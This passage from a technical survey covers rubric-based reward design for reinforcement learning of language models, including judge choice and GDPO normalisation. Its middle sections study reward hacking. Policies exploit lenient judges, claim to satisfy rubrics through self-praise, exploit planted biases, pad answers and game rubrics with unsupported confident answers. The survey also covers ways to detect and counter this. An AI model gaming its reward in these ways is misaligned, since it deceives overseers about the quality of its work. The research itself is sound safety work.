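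Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how often rewards differ within a group. In October 2026, at the investment company Vanguard, they trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions as search queries. Each group contained eight rewrites of one question. The first reward recorded only whether the search found the answer, the second graded the search results, and the third added a rubric based on experts' assessments of about 100 rewrites.

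| Reward | Groups with different rewards | Answer in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Found or not found | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

Grading the search results gave GRPO far more groups to learn from, but the trained model did no better than a search with the original question. Adding the rubric barely changed the share of usable groups, but it raised the success rate by about 2 points. Two judges not used in training also rated the answers from those searches slightly higher. A reward therefore needs to distinguish between responses, and the differences need to reflect what makes a response better.

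### The same rubric with a different judge

The choice of judge can matter as much as the decision to use a rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' questions and rubrics with five different judges. The untrained model scored 25.7% on HealthBench and the trained ones scored between 29.6% and 33.9%, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

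Gunjal and colleagues had also varied the judge, comparing the final scores of policies trained with a medical rubric and with a plain score.

| Judge | Rubric | Plain score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

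They conclude that rubrics help small judges most. The result for the 7-billion-parameter judge fits this, but the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing.

Averaging two judges' scores does not reliably improve the trained policy. When Liu and colleagues averaged the scores of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the policy reached 30.7% on HealthBench, between the 29.6% and 33.8% it reached with each judge alone. They then replaced a rollout's reward with the group average whenever the judges strongly disagreed, which gives that rollout an advantage of zero. This affected only about 5% of rollouts but raised the result to 34.7%.

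They also tried to use the judges' uncertainty. A judge that answers "4" may have given almost as much probability to "3", so the software read the probabilities of all five possible ratings and calculated their average:

$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p(k)$$

It then gave more weight to the judge whose probabilities were less spread out. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, this scored 33.0% on HealthBench, and also ignoring strong disagreements raised the score to 36.4%. But GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so the policy may have benefited from learning its preferences. On GPQA-Diamond, the best combination scored 41.2%, only 0.6 points above the best single judge.

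### When does a rubric make judgements worse?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on rubrics and reports several unfavourable results. In one study, giving GPT-4o carelessly generated rubrics reduced its accuracy at judging responses from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average over 1,147 difficult comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues found no such advantage for human rubrics, but their synthetic rubrics drew on reference answers.

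Some qualities are hard to divide into criteria. On expert legal tasks, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, where 1 is perfect agreement, while comparing responses in pairs gave 0.908. Another study found that when completeness matters, a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one verdict can outperform a judge that checks each item separately, because separate checks make it harder to notice what is missing. This fits the small advantage Gunjal and colleagues found for one overall score.

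A weighted average also ignores how criteria depend on one another. In the bicarbonate example, a response could earn points for showing each step of the calculation even if it then recommends giving the full 780 milliequivalents at once. The survey describes reward designs that model such dependencies, and others in which failing a critical criterion cancels the points earned on the others.

Most of these unfavourable results measure how well judges assess existing responses, not what a policy learns from the judges' scores. A fixed rubric also becomes less informative during training as the policy improves. Once every rollout satisfies every criterion, the rubric can't separate a good response from an excellent one. Some of the projects in the survey therefore write new criteria during training, based on differences between the policy's current responses and those of a reference model.

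## How do models raise a rubric score without writing better answers, and what helps?

A rubric score can rise for the wrong reasons in two ways. In judge failure, the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In rubric failure, the judge applies the criteria correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

Suppose a rubric for explaining why antibiotics don't cure a cold has a single criterion, that the response identifies colds as viral. A judge that credits a response saying only that germs cause colds has made an error, which a better judge would avoid. But even a better judge should give full marks to a response that calls colds viral and then recommends taking leftover antibiotics, because the flaw is in the rubric.

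### Measuring judge failure

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

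A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded responses from different stages of training. The panel's scores had no influence on the training. Because the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, any gap between their scores comes from disagreement about whether responses met the criteria.

The exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's newly earned credit the panel rejects. The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart:

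$$\text{exploitation rate at } t=\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,J_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,N_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of criterion $j$ for question $i$. $N_{ij}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_{ij}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

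| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The model trained with the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, the panel's average score for its responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Its HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed near that level.

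Part of the increase in the exploitation rate probably comes from genuine improvements becoming rarer, which can raise the rate even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. But the weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so over-crediting also grew.

A larger policy did not solve the problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

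The panel is also imperfect, so some of the 15–21% of new credits it rejected may have been correct. On criteria labelled by human experts, the strong judge did about as well as each panel member, with F1 scores of about 80.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits, then had a smaller model sort the explanations. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion in their data asks a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The judge could wrongly credit this criterion in three ways:

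- It accepts part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases). The response mentions the increase in plasma but not the dilution.
- It treats something implied as if the response had stated it (34.6%). The response says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the explanation itself.
- It matches the topic instead of the exact claim (29.4%). The response says that blood volume changes during pregnancy.

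The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. The grading instructions already required both judges to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore work better than repeating the instruction, though the study didn't test this.

Policies can also learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric without providing the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for such language. Instructing the same judge not to give credit for such claims alone lowered the model's score from 0.830 to 0.404.

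Before reinforcement learning, this model had learned from responses that a teacher wrote to satisfy the rubrics. Another model had started with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on its own responses. The search flagged only 1.7% of that model's responses, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 under the stricter instruction. The starting point for reinforcement learning can therefore affect which shortcuts a model learns.

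### When the rubric leaves out what matters

To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the untrained model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

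| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics may explain this reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

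During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for including specific content, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding errors and unwanted content. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues found correlations but did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance, so their results don't show whether the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline in quality. They also trained only one model in each setting, so another random seed might give a different result.

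The judging method also disadvantaged long responses. The judges scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, giving the lowest score for five or more, so a longer response with the same proportion of errors would score lower. The instructions also asked them to favour a short, accurate response over a long list with several mistakes. Checkpoints that satisfied more presence criteria tended to make more incorrect claims, but there was almost no correlation between the criteria satisfied and the proportion of claims that were incorrect. The trained model's responses were certainly longer and less focused, but the evidence that a larger proportion of their claims were false is much weaker.

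The same comparison on HealthBench prompts gave a smaller decline in overall quality, 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 76% of their weight to presence criteria. But the model wasn't trained on those rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality didn't see them. The difference more likely comes from the prompts or from the trained model's shorter responses to them.

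### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers don't know all of a judge's biases or when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to the reward:

$$r_{\text{training}}=r_{\text{rubric}}+\alpha b$$

The bonus $b$ is 1 if a response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The researchers recorded the rubric score separately to see whether responses improved apart from the bonus.

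The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and health conversations from HealthBench. On each dataset, they tested four features in separate runs: specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Exploitation occurred in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

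Onset varied from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues link this to how often the feature accompanied good responses early in training, which they measured with an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_{\text{good}}/(1-p_{\text{good}})}{p_{\text{poor}}/(1-p_{\text{poor}})}$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{poor}}$ are the shares of good and poor responses that have the feature. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in good responses than in poor ones.

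| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |

Within each dataset, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. This makes sense because a feature that often appears in good responses is also reinforced by their rubric rewards. But there were only six runs, and the ratio leaves out how often the policy produces the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two features, blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, went unexploited because they were too rare. This fits the earlier finding that exposure, which combines a pattern's frequency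 with its acceptance rate, predicts what a policy exploits.

Once exploitation started, most features spread rapidly, but the format on VerInstruct spread slowly. It was also the hardest feature to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the format correctly in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but didn't make the format spread faster afterward.

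The models also learned less when the reward was biased. Training with the unbiased reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the unbiased reward raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with each of the three biases that the models exploited lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general conversation benchmark, sometimes barely changed, perhaps because its judge also gave higher scores for the features that the biases rewarded.

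Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find when the exploitation began, using training logs. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late responses, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on which model it used. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed exploitation in three runs. Every run in this comparison contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms.

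### Which countermeasures address which failure?

| Countermeasure | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger judge | Judge failure | More expensive grading of every rollout |
| Stop training early | Judge failure | Extra sampling at each checkpoint |
| Drop criteria at random | Judge failure | Almost none |
| Repair rubrics before training | Rubric failure | Repeated model calls for each rubric |
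| Test rubrics on impossible tasks | Rubric failure, which it detects but doesn't fix | Carefully researched test tasks |
| Update rubrics during training | Rubric failure | Continual rewriting and a changing reward |

A stronger judge has the clearest effect on judge failure, since it kept the exploitation rate low and stable in both subjects. It also reduced the decline in quality measured without a rubric. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

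A program can check some criteria without a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value into its output when the response doesn't contain it. A judge scores the criteria that a program can't check. The method also sets the reward to zero if a response clearly fails any essential criterion.

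A 30-billion-parameter vision-language model trained with this method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than with an accuracy reward alone, depending on the training data. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more reliable checking from the benefit of having a rubric.

### Knowing when to stop

If the training judge's score keeps rising while real quality falls, it can't show when to stop. A stronger panel can, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which they calculate from the policy's own probabilities:

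$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(o\mid x)-\log\pi(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ writes ten responses to each prompt $x$ with the rubric $C$ in view. The software then calculates how probable each response $o$ is without the rubric and with it, subtracts the second value from the first, and divides the result by the response's length in tokens, $|o|$. This gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it writes with the rubric in view.

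Those responses make a useful target because a model can satisfy a rubric much better when it sees the rubric. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on the medical rubrics when the model saw them and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the lower score above 0.38.

The gap correlated strongly with the panel's score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. In medical runs on three model sizes, the checkpoint with the best gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on the panel's 0–100 scale. The checkpoint with the best training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it, so choosing by the gap avoided only a small drop in quality in these runs.

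The gap can't show when the rubric itself fails, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though judges that didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every step. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", also appear in many rubrics, so a response template can earn credit on many prompts at once. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly leave out a fraction $f$ of the criteria at each training step and score the response on the rest:

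$$\tilde r=\frac{\sum_j m_jw_jc_j}{\sum_j m_jw_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the software keeps criterion $j$ and 0 if not, $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, and $c_j$ is the judge's verdict on it. All rollouts in a group have to use the same criteria, or GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics. The method always keeps at least three criteria. It needs no extra judge calls, because the judge already grades the full rubric in one call.

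If $\delta_j$ is the difference between a response's verdict on a criterion and the group average, dropout gives the response's weighted lead over the group a mean and variance of

$$(1-f)\sum_j w_j\delta_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_j^2 .$$

Suppose two responses each lead their group by 1 point. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, while the other gains 0.25 on each of four criteria. When the software randomly drops half the criteria, both leads average 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.25. The signal is noisier for the response that depends on one criterion, which may slow the learning of narrow shortcuts. But those shortcuts still earn as much on average as broader improvements. Yang and colleagues present this argument as motivation for the method, not as an established mechanism.

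They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, then graded responses to new questions, using rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores in percent over steps 400 to 600, when exploitation was well under way.

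| Model | Test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, are the most convincing. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. On HealthBench-Hard, the gains may be no larger than the variation between runs. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped scored 23.1, almost the same as with none dropped.

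Dropout slows the decline in quality but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peak score was often about the same with and without dropout. On HealthBench-Hard, it was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped, so stopping at the right time would have worked nearly as well. Dropout is most useful when developers can't tell when to stop training.

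Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. With 60% dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.7 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly less than without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. The model scored 27.0 when the criteria that best separated the rollouts were given more weight. The policy may have been learning to exploit those criteria, but a difference of about one point could also be chance.

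Similar criteria can weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes them 50% of the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six reported comparisons. However, the largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, came from comparing the later of two runs with each method. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

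All these scores come from rubrics. They show that dropout helps on criteria the policy didn't train on, but they don't show whether it prevents the long, unfocused answers that judges without a rubric disliked.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for weaknesses in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents:

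1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task.
2. The judge grades the response. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge checks whether the flaw is real and serious.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The method accepts the revision if the flawed response loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain intact.
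5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, the original rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair agent adds a criterion to catch the error.

The researchers tested the rubrics by checking how often the rubrics gave the better of two responses a higher score. The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best alternative. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing a full flawed response. The repaired rubrics had hardly any more criteria than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria.

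The researchers then trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ChasingTail, an alternative method, refines criteria by comparing good responses.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | HealthBench-Hard |
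|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Written in one attempt | 32.9% | 30.2% | 29.6% |
| ChasingTail | 40.0% | 31.9% | 30.0% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% | 32.2% |

Adjusting for length removes most of ChasingTail's gain over the untrained model and puts RubricArmor ahead. This is indirect evidence that repaired rubrics encourage less padding. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure exploitation during training, and they used closely related judges for training (GPT-4.1-mini) and testing (GPT-4.1). The method also depends on the quality judge, because a mistaken objection could add a bad criterion to the rubric. Developers run the repeated model calls only once per rubric, before training starts.

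Another option is to change how criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria into dimensions and requires a response to satisfy the criteria in each dimension together, instead of adding up separate points. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) balances the dimensions of a rubric because the total score can hide differences between them. Both methods can limit how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, but neither can penalise a flaw that no criterion covers.

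### Testing rubrics on impossible tasks

A rubric may reward a confident answer that the evidence doesn't support. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. One task demands an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied evidence gives no such figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for "0.0%" on one criterion, treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An attacking model that gave this answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response that explained the problem scored 36.

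A rubric counts as exploited if an attack scores at least as high as the honest response and makes claims the evidence doesn't support. Another model checks those claims against a list of what the evidence allows. On 150 tasks, attacks exploited between 8% and 26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. Attacks never exploited rubrics based on the lists themselves on these 45 tasks, but the test setup partly guarantees this result because the checking model used the same lists.

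Asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat. On the difficult tasks, it reduced the exploitation rate from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the reduction for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for the three comparisons.

The absolute exploitation rates depend heavily on the checking model. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. Results can also vary when the same model writes a rubric for the same task more than once. Claude Opus 4.8 made six attempts per task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some of its rubrics were exploited and others were not.

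The test probably overstates the immediate danger in training, because the attacker reads the rubric, while a policy normally has to find the same weakness by trial and error. The test is therefore more useful for comparing ways of writing rubrics than for predicting how often a policy will exploit them. It also covers only unsupported claims, not faults such as excessive length.

### Changing the rubric during training

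Even a carefully repaired rubric can miss flaws that appear only as the policy changes, so some methods revise the rubric during training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes DR Tulu, a project that adds negative criteria when it detects new forms of reward hacking. This addresses the shortage of penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but only after the reward hacking has started.

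Other methods update the rubric when its criteria stop separating good responses from better ones. *RARE* (2026) found that as training continued, a growing share of the initial criteria gave full credit to all eight rollouts in a group. To test an update, the researchers trained two copies of the same checkpoint on the same data for 20 steps, one with the original rubric and one with a revised rubric. Training with the revised rubric led to higher final scores in all three comparisons. This is a well-controlled test of one update, but 20 steps are too few to show whether the policy would later exploit the new criteria.

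The methods differ in how often they revise the rubric and how much of it they keep. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy at every step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to training the rubric writer only when rewards have stopped separating responses for some time. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a base rubric fixed and adds new criteria to it. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise and reweight the criteria while preserving the initial rubric's intent.

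A new criterion can separate responses by something other than quality, so *EvoRubric* also rewards its rubric writer for valid criteria. New criteria also don't help if the judge misapplies them. Once the rubric changes, a higher reward no longer shows that the policy has improved, so developers need a separate, fixed test. *MetaRubric*, for example, evaluates its policy on separate prompts with three stronger judges.

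## How should format, accuracy and rubric rewards be combined?

Many training runs use several rewards at once, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with

$$r=r_{\text{accuracy}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{format}}$$

and normalised the total within each group, as GRPO normally does. A weighted sum can work well. In *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, the small GSM8K experiment with answer tags, weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format improved both. But the weight doesn't reliably control how much the format matters, because GRPO rescales the total in every group.

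### What happens to the weights

Suppose that all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them have the required format. With a format weight of 0.1, those four get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05. The advantages are then +1 for the formatted answers and −1 for the others. A weight of 0.01 or 10 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

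The weight has its intended effect only when some answers are right and others wrong. If four of the eight are right, and half of the right and half of the wrong answers are well formed, a format weight of 0.1 produces these advantages:

| | Well formed | Badly formed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer | −0.90 | −1.09 |

Good format raises an answer's advantage by 0.2 here, compared with 2.0 in the group where every answer is wrong. A small format weight therefore doesn't stop the policy from learning only about format on hard questions. Similarly, when every answer is right, badly formatted answers can get an advantage of −1.

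When all the responses in a group receive the same accuracy reward, any secondary reward that differs between them determines their advantages. This problem fades for format once every response complies, but a reward that keeps varying, such as one for length, can keep determining the advantages in these groups throughout training.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe another loss of information. Take groups of two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO assigns −1 and +1 in both cases, so a response that meets two goals gets no more reinforcement than a response that meets one. (Liu and colleagues give ±0.71, because they divide by $G-1$ when calculating the standard deviation.)

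### Normalising each reward separately

Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_m w_m\,\frac{r_{m,i}-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $r_{m,i}$ is rollout $i$'s score on reward $m$, $w_m$ is that reward's weight, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores on that reward. The software then normalises these sums over the whole batch of questions, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

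The table compares the two methods for two rollouts and equal weights, before the batch step.

| First rollout earns | Second rollout earns | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One reward | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Nothing | Both rewards | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| Format only | Accuracy only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With GDPO, a small format weight also has a small effect. In the all-wrong group of eight, a weight of 0.1 gives advantages of ±0.1 instead of ±1. The batch step then rescales all groups together, so this group still has much less influence than one with both right and wrong answers.

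As the last row shows, GDPO doesn't separate every tie. When three rollouts each earn one of two equally weighted rewards, the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel out, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would distinguish between these rollouts.

Separate normalisation can also give too much weight to a rare success, so developers still have to choose the reward weights carefully. Suppose four of eight answers are right but badly formed, and the only well-formed answer is wrong. With equal weights, GRPO gives the well-formed answer and the right answers the same advantage, 0.77. GDPO gives the well-formed wrong answer 1.65 and each right answer only 0.62. Lowering the format weight to 0.1 corrects this, changing GDPO's advantages to −0.74 for the well-formed wrong answer and 0.96 for each right answer.

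Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, using four rollouts per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives results on a standard tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
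| 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 0% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | – | 40.9% |
| 3 billion | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | – | 82.2% |

GDPO did better throughout, though by less than 2 points for the larger model. Part of the benefit may come from reweighting the rewards, because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward in the plain sum, while GDPO puts them on the same scale. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would help show how much of the benefit comes from this reweighting.

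Dr. GRPO removes the division, which also preserves small weights and distinguishes a total of 1 from a total of 2. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never learned the format, possibly because the format reward had too little influence beside the much wider correctness reward.

The results were less uniform in mathematics, where Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in 10 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15. The largest accuracy gap was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, which scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. But the model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mostly avoided the drop in accuracy that occurred when GRPO shortened the responses.

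### Floors and gates

Developers can make one reward depend on another instead of adding them together. With a floor, a response gets a format reward only when its answer scores zero. With a gate, a response gets one reward only if it also earns another. The table compares the rewards under each design.

| Design | Right, well formed | Right, badly formed | Wrong, well formed | Wrong, badly formed |
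|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, format weight 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Accuracy paid only if the format is valid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format paid only if the answer is right | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A floor, like the one Jayadas and colleagues used for their small search agent, stops format from affecting the ranking of right answers. (The table applies only if the extractor can still read a badly formed answer.) The floor doesn't fix all-wrong groups, though, because a floor of 0.1 produces the same ±1 advantages there as a weighted sum. Those advantages can be useful if the policy still has to learn to finish its responses, but they give it no information about how to solve the problem.

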